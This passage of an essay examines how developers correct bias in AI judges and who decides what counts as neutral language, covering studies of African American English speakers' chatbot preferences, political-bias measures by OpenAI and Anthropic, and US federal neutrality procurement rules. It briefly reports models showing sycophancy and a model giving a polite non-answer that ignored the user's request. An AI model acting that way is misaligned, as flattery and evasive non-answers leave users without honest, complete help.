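Slovic's answer is to help people build a preference openly. He quotes a proposal that survey designers should work as architects, not as archaeologists. There is some evidence that people can learn to be consistent, since two studies eliminated the reversals between bets through repetition, feedback and harsh penalties. That doesn't show that the players had consistent preferences to begin with. A developer who follows Slovic's approach would tell raters what a good letter is and admit to having set the standard. Other people could then dispute the standard, which is difficult if the developer describes the change only as removing bias.

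### Outside facts and swapped sides

The most direct way to test a correction is to check whether it makes judgements more accurate by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. Infante and colleagues accept that such standards sometimes exist. When energy companies sell the same electricity under complicated tariffs, a customer who pays more for the same amount has made a mistake. Similarly, we can check a transcript against a recording, or the deadline in a letter to a tenant against the law.

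Many judgements have no such standard, and a poor substitute can bring the bias back. If a developer checks a hiring model against managers' past decisions, and those managers marked candidates down for using AAE, a model with the same bias will look accurate. Even a factual check may cover only part of the judgement, since a letter can give the right deadline and still be too curt to send.

A second test is to apply the same correction where the original bias runs the other way. Suppose a developer adds 2 points to every informal letter. This closes the gap among raters who favour formal letters by 2 points, but widens it to 4 among raters who favour informal letters by 2 points. A method that removed the influence of formality would close both gaps, so the developer has only added a preference for informality. Bhalla and Gligorić's longer prompt failed a test of this kind, because it made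 a model that already tended to contradict users do so more.

Passing this test shows that the correction treats both sides alike, but not that formality should have no influence. Sometimes the two sides call for different responses. A chatbot should respond more urgently to a patient who has decided to stop taking their tablets than to one who has decided to continue, even if both messages sound equally certain.

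### Does useful sensitivity survive?

A correction can remove a bias by making a judge less sensitive to everything. For example, instructions against sycophancy also made models less willing to learn from reliable sources. To check for this, a developer can vary both the content and the wording in the same test. In this invented example, some letters give a tenant the wrong deadline.

| Letter | Original score | After correction 1 | After correction 2 |
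|---|---|---|---|
| Right deadline, formal | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Right deadline, informal | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Wrong deadline, formal | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Wrong deadline, informal | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Both corrections remove the 2-point advantage of formal letters. The original judge took off 3 points for a wrong deadline. Correction 1 keeps that penalty, but correction 2 reduces it to 1 point, which makes the judge worse at its main task. A developer who tested only letters with the right deadline would see no difference between the two corrections except a slightly lower average.

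Somebody has to decide which kinds of sensitivity the judge should keep. It should clearly still notice a wrong deadline. It's harder to say whether it should notice that a letter sounds angry, because anger could be a matter of style or a sign to the landlord that the tenant is about to sue. Since a writer's choice of words can be evidence, as with "half full" and "half empty", tests should include texts in the writers' own words as well as artificial rewrites. Otherwise the developer may train a judge to ignore something it ought to notice.

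### Who should judge the result?

People who design a correction are poor judges of it because they are likely to share the preferences behind it. The three AAE speakers who preferred the steered text in *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* belonged to the research team. A developer can instead hire outside evaluators, hide which version was corrected, and avoid the word "debiased" in the instructions.

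Outside evaluators can still share a bias with the designers, and with each other. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. A panel from one country might agree completely but only be expressing a local norm. LLM judges may agree for a similar reason if they learned from much the same text. Choosing evaluators who speak different dialects helps, as does reporting where they disagree, since an average would hide the disagreement.

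The people affected by a correction have a different kind of authority, because what suits them partly depends on what they want. A developer could show AAE speakers replies in both dialects, explain the disadvantages each might have for them, and ask which they would choose on reflection. Their answer is good evidence about v, the part of the gap that reflects real value. But it is also a choice, and the way of asking can influence it too. Bernheim and Rangel make this objection to asking people to choose between their own conflicting choices. If the new choice conflicts with the old ones, giving it priority requires a further judgement, and asking people to choose again raises the same problem.

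The outcome of reflection can also depend on who guides it. Leonard Savage, who devised a set of axioms for rational choice, found that some of his own choices between gambles violated them. He redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets and noticed that 89 of the tickets paid the same whichever option he took. This convinced him that the axioms were right, although he still felt drawn to his original choices. When Slovic and Tversky argued with other people about the same kind of problem in 1974, some changed their minds about which answer was rational. They may have recognised a mistake, or a skilled arguer may have talked them out of a reasonable view.

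The philosopher Douglas MacLean, whom Slovic discusses, sees the same danger when a doctor helps a patient choose a treatment. If the patient forms a preference during the conversation, the doctor is helping to create it and must avoid dominating the patient. A developer can reduce this risk by having people with opposing views explain the options, changing who speaks first, and asking again some weeks later. If AAE speakers give the same answer each time, that answer is less likely to be a product of how they were asked. If their answers keep changing, the developer has no settled preference to restore and could let each user choose.

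## Who decides what counts as neutral or appropriate language?

There is no objective test for whether a chatbot should answer in African American English (AAE) or which words describe a political dispute neutrally, so somebody's judgement has to serve as the standard. Letting users choose still leaves the developer with decisions, such as which options to offer and which to make the default.

### What AAE speakers want from a chatbot

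In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) had Black Americans who speak AAE try two simulated chatbots, one using AAE and the other Standard American English (SAE). Participants watched two short videos and answered ten hard questions about each, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. For each question, they saw only the opening of the chatbot's answer, for example "Of course, I think it's…" from the SAE chatbot or "Fa sho, I feel like it's…" from the AAE chatbot. They then chose whether to use the chatbot's answer or work it out themselves.

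The researchers ran the same experiment with speakers of Queer slang, for whom the second chatbot used phrases such as "Yasss queen!" The main analysis covers 399 AAE speakers and 406 speakers of Queer slang. All of them said that the second chatbot definitely sounded like their variety and that the SAE chatbot did not.

| | AAE speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the SAE chatbot | 70% | 50% |
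| Used the SAE chatbot's answers | 72% | 71% |
| Used the other chatbot's answers | 68% | 69% |

AAE speakers also trusted the SAE chatbot more and found it more satisfying, though these differences were small (d of about 0.2). Their comments varied widely. One said the AAE chatbot's answers "felt more like me talking", while another said it seemed not to know "how to speak proper English". A third disliked the idea of AI using AAE, especially if the programmer wasn't Black.

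Basoah and colleagues think AAE speakers preferred SAE mainly because the chatbot's AAE was unnatural or disrespectful. This is plausible, since GPT-4 wrote the phrases and the people who checked that they sounded like AAE could come from any background. One opening, used for a question about a watch that a woman wore in one short video, was "Yo, I'm kinda sure it be". This is probably wrong in AAE, where "be" marks something habitual. But the experiment didn't test better AAE, so it can't show how many people would still have preferred SAE.

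Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025), in *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, asked 104 Black Americans about seven uses of a language model, including a work assistant, a customer service chatbot, an online teacher and autocomplete for emails and texts. For each use, participants could choose SAE, AAE, automatic matching, a switch between the two, or no preference. They chose SAE and the switch most often. They tended to prefer SAE in formal settings and were more open to AAE in casual ones.

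Participants wanted SAE for emails but were more willing to accept automatic matching for text messages. The model completes the user's own writing in both cases, so the difference probably comes from who will read it. Sandoval and colleagues conclude that Black Americans want at least the option of AAE. Many participants did, but those who chose "always SAE" for a particular use rejected the option to switch dialects, which was also offered.

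Another 228 Black Americans rated how much they agreed with statements about passages, such as that the text contained features of AAE, from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On that statement, transcripts of real interviews with Black Americans averaged 0.18, and GPT-4o-mini's continuations of them averaged 1.18. Sandoval and colleagues count the higher score in the models' favour, but acknowledge that some AAE speakers could find the use of AAE excessive. Raters slightly agreed that Llama 3's continuations of tweets sounded like mockery (0.14), but disagreed that the original tweets did (−0.79).

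On average, the raters also disagreed that the original tweets contained features of AAE (−0.57), although the tweets came from a collection of AAE. Either the collection is poor or it was compiled using a different definition of AAE from the raters', and a developer who wants "authentic" AAE would have to decide whether to trust the collection or the raters.

### SAE for everyone, matching, or asking

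Using SAE for everyone would suit most participants in Basoah and colleagues' study. Models also wouldn't have to guess a user's dialect, which they often get wrong, or risk sounding like a caricature. But it would disappoint the 30% who preferred AAE, and it makes one group's dialect the normal way for a machine to talk.

The argument for having a chatbot match a user's dialect is that people shouldn't have to give up their dialect to use it. This is most persuasive when the model is finishing a user's own sentence, because switching to Standard American English then changes how the user sounds to someone else.

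Asking users what they want avoids guessing, but the result depends on how many people answer. Suppose 100 AAE speakers write to a chatbot in AAE, 70 of them want replies in SAE, and only half of those who dislike the default find the setting that changes it.

| Policy | People who get the variety they want |
|---|---|
| Always SAE | 70 |
| Always match the user | 30 |
| SAE by default, with a setting | 85 |
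| Matching by default, with a setting | 65 |
| Ask everyone before replying | 100 |

Asking every user does best here, but it would soon become annoying. Sandoval and colleagues' results suggest that one answer wouldn't cover every use, so the chatbot would have to ask separately about emails, texts and homework. For factual questions, the best practical policy on current evidence seems to be to default to SAE, with an easily found setting to change it. That could change if chatbots produced better AAE or had a different group of users. Speakers of Queer slang split almost evenly, so either default would suit about as many of them.

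Counting preferences gives each one equal weight, whatever the reason for it. Someone who finds SAE clearer has a good reason to want it. Someone who thinks AAE is improper English is mistaken about its grammar, but might still choose SAE after learning this. Someone who objects to a company imitating Black speech might accept AAE from a Black-owned developer, or might not accept it from any machine. A developer who overrides the "proper English" preference because it reflects prejudice may be right about its origin, but still gives that user a reply they didn't want.

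### Three measures of political slant

Politically neutral wording raises the same difficulty, and people on each side may also see a word the other side considers neutral as slanted. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, each published a method for measuring political bias.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states the aim that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction. LLMBase's *OpenAI Political Bias Evaluation Framework for ChatGPT Shows 30% Improvement in GPT-5* (2025) reports that OpenAI tested for bias with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, from neutral policy questions to emotionally charged ones. AINews' *OpenAI reports 30% reduction in political bias with GPT-5* adds that each prompt had a reference answer that followed the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. A grading system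 scored replies for five kinds of bias, such as belittling the user's view or amplifying it.

OpenAI found its models close to objective on neutral prompts and moderately biased on charged ones, with 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in earlier models (Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*). OpenAI measured this against its own idea of an objective answer, so someone who rejects that idea has no reason to call the change a reduction in bias.

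Anthropic compares a model's replies to pairs of requests on the same US political topic, one leaning left and the other leaning right, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). For example, one request might ask for an essay in favour of a higher minimum wage and the other for an essay against it. If the model writes a full essay for one side and a cautious paragraph for the other, it is treating them unevenly.

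This removes the need for a reference answer, but a grader still has to judge whether two replies are equally good. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did most of the grading and itself scored 95% for even-handedness, compared with 94% for Claude Opus 4.1, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4, as *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* reports.

Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade 250 prompts as a check. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that the two graders differed most on Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of replies even-handed when one was polite and neutral in tone but didn't do what the user asked. Llama 4's low score therefore depends partly on whether a polite non-answer counts as unequal treatment.

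Paired requests can also miss a slant that appears in both replies. Suppose a model calls one side of the abortion debate "anti-abortion" whoever is asking. Its two essays could be equally long, thorough and respectful, and the pair would pass. People who call themselves "pro-life" might still say the model had adopted their opponents' vocabulary. Anthropic's test checks for invariance, so a model can pass by making the same contestable choice every time.

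Westwood, Grimmer and Hall asked members of the public to judge popular models' answers on contentious topics. Harrison (2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant. Because both parties saw it, the result is unlikely to come only from Republicans' hostility to the models. Prompting could also move many models towards a more neutral stance that more users trusted.

But perceived slant is a good measure of error only when neither side is closer to the facts. If the evidence strongly favours one party's position, an accurate answer will probably look slanted to many readers, and they might trust a vaguer answer more because it is less informative.

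| Measure | What the graders see | Whose judgement is the yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Single replies, with reference answers | OpenAI's, as written in its Model Spec |
| Anthropic | Replies to a left-leaning and a right-leaning request | Anthropic's idea of even-handedness, as Claude applies it |
| Westwood, Grimmer and Hall | Models' answers on contentious topics | The American public's |

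Each measure can detect something the others might miss, so a model that did well on all three would be less likely to favour one side. But all three rely on American ideas of left, right and centre, or on ideas from American companies, and a reader in Sweden or Brazil may put the centre somewhere else.

### Neutrality as a condition of sale

In July 2025, US President Donald Trump signed an executive order requiring language models bought by federal agencies to be neutral. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the order forbids models from favouring "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). It also forbids developers from deliberately building in partisan judgements, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. A second principle, truth-seeking, requires models to be accurate and to admit uncertainty where the evidence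 is incomplete or conflicting.

A government has to specify what it is buying, and the public ratings give it some reason to worry about slant. But DEI is the only dogma named in that passage, and many Americans regard it as a matter of fairness. Axios noted that the order's definition of political bias leans towards the government's own positions. A developer who removed vocabulary associated with DEI but kept its opponents' vocabulary would be replacing one preference with another.

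The White House budget office turned the order into instructions for agencies that December. The memo by Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask sellers for four things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of the model, system or data
- guidance for users
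- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles.

They may also ask for the results of bias tests, including tests with paired prompts. The memo sets no pass mark and no test that every model must take. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting sellers evaluate themselves, which means a company could choose the measure on which its model does best.

Agencies have since written their own versions. Under a contract clause in the Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a model may not by default "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint". Read literally, this conflicts with the principle of truth-seeking. For example, an accurate answer about whether human activity is warming the planet disfavours the view that it isn't. The clause doesn't rank the two principles. If the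 department reasonably decides that a seller has broken the clause, it can demand a correction at no extra cost and withhold payment if the seller doesn't make it.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, softened its AI contract clause after starting with stricter wording. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) quotes a trade group's objection that companies reselling someone else's model cannot generally "guarantee model neutrality". The version that became mandatory for new contracts on October 19, 2026 drops most mentions of "unbiased AI principles". It calls for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity, but the government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content".

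Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said this phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the shorter clause left less room for political misuse, but still left some.

On October 20 the Pentagon sent its buyers template contract language, which they can adapt to each purchase. Its memo describes compliance with the White House directives as mandatory. The order therefore remains in force, but its requirements vary by agency and contract. The budget office's memo expires in December 2027 unless its director extends it. Since officials judge compliance, a later administration could object to different outputs without changing the wording.

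### Spreading the decision among more people

Developers can consult a panel instead of relying on one judge. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum. Such sessions can reveal objections that OpenAI's staff would miss, but OpenAI still chooses whom to invite and what to do with their advice.

On a panel that represents the US population, Black Americans could be outvoted on whether chatbots should reply in AAE. They made up about 13.6% of the population in 2022, so they would hold about 14 of 100 seats. A panel of AAE speakers would have more claim to decide, but its majority might still impose its taste on the rest. The designer decides who belongs on the panel, how to phrase the question, and whether 51 votes are enough.

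Another method preserves disagreement between raters instead of averaging their labels. Gordon, Lam and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, trained a model to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would label a comment. The developer chooses the characteristics of the jury's members, and the system fills the seats with simulated raters and combines their predicted votes. In a trial, the juries that practitioners chose changed 14% of the classifications.

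An invented example shows how much the seats can matter. Suppose the system predicts that 30% of AAE speakers and 70% of other raters would call a phrase offensive. On a jury of 12 with n AAE speakers, the expected number of votes for "offensive" is

0.3n + 0.7(12 − n) = 8.4 − 0.4n

With two AAE speakers, this comes to 7.6 votes and the phrase counts as offensive, but with eight the total is 5.2 and the phrase doesn't. Unlike an ordinary majority label, the system shows that the result depends on who votes. But the designer still chooses which characteristics define the groups and how many seats each group gets.

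Those characteristics may matter as much as the numbers. Sap and colleagues' studies of raters' attitudes suggest that choosing jurors by political outlook might change the verdict on AAE posts more than choosing them by race. Simulated jurors can also misrepresent the people they stand for, especially if few members of a group rated the original data.

In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) extend the idea from labels to a chatbot's answers. A model could present several reasonable answers, adopt a perspective the user selects, or give answers in the same proportions as some population would. Somebody would still have to decide which answers are reasonable, which perspectives to offer, or which population to copy.

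Publishing a standard, as OpenAI does with its Model Spec, lets people outside the company see and challenge its aims. The standard still needs interpretation, as Claude's and GPT-5's conflicting assessments of Llama 4's polite non-answers show. Publishing the disputed cases and the reasons for each decision would help more than publishing general principles such as "objectivity", which nearly everyone accepts.

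User settings go furthest in letting users decide. OpenAI's settings let people adjust a chatbot's tone or give it standing instructions, and the company says that these controls don't change the facts. Style is easy to separate from fact when the choice is between a warm and a blunt answer about tax deadlines, but harder when a user asks a chatbot to say "death tax" instead of "estate tax". "Death tax" suggests that everybody who dies has to pay, though most estates in the United States owe nothing. OpenAI has to decide whether to treat such a request as a matter of style, which settings to offer, and which apply by default.

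Settings can't help when many people read the same text. A court transcript, a newspaper headline or a city's notice about water charges must have one wording, whatever each reader would have chosen.

### The case for a single standard

Designers still make many choices whichever procedure they use, so they might do better to set one standard openly and apply it to everyone. The standard could be useful without being neutral. For example, everyone in a country needs to drive on the same side of the road, even though neither side is more neutral than the other.

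Suppose a city uses a chatbot to tell tenants whether they qualify for help with their rent. If every tenant in the same position gets the same reply, the city's lawyers can check it once, tenants can compare what they received, and a journalist can quote it. If the chatbot adapts its reply to each tenant, an auditor who finds two different replies has to work out whether the advice differs or only the style. The advice may differ, since models have changed their medical advice when only the patient's tone or spelling differed. This is a particular risk for dialects with few speakers, because developers are less likely to find people who can check replies in them.

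A fixed standard also makes political pressure easier to notice. If a developer publishes the wording its model uses to describe abortion or immigration, critics on both sides can challenge the same text, and anyone can see if it changes after an election. With thousands of personalised versions, the developer could change the wording for some users and few people would find out.

The comparison with driving is imperfect because keeping left takes about the same effort for every driver, while a standard based on SAE takes none for people who already speak it. A developer can reduce this unfairness by standardising only the replies and training the model to understand every variety that users write in. The speakers in the study by Oh and colleagues wanted roughly this.

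Even so, the argument depends on people needing to compare or check what they receive, as tenants do with decisions about their rent. Someone using autocomplete to text their sister doesn't need the same wording a stranger gets, and has a better claim than the developer to decide how the message should sound.
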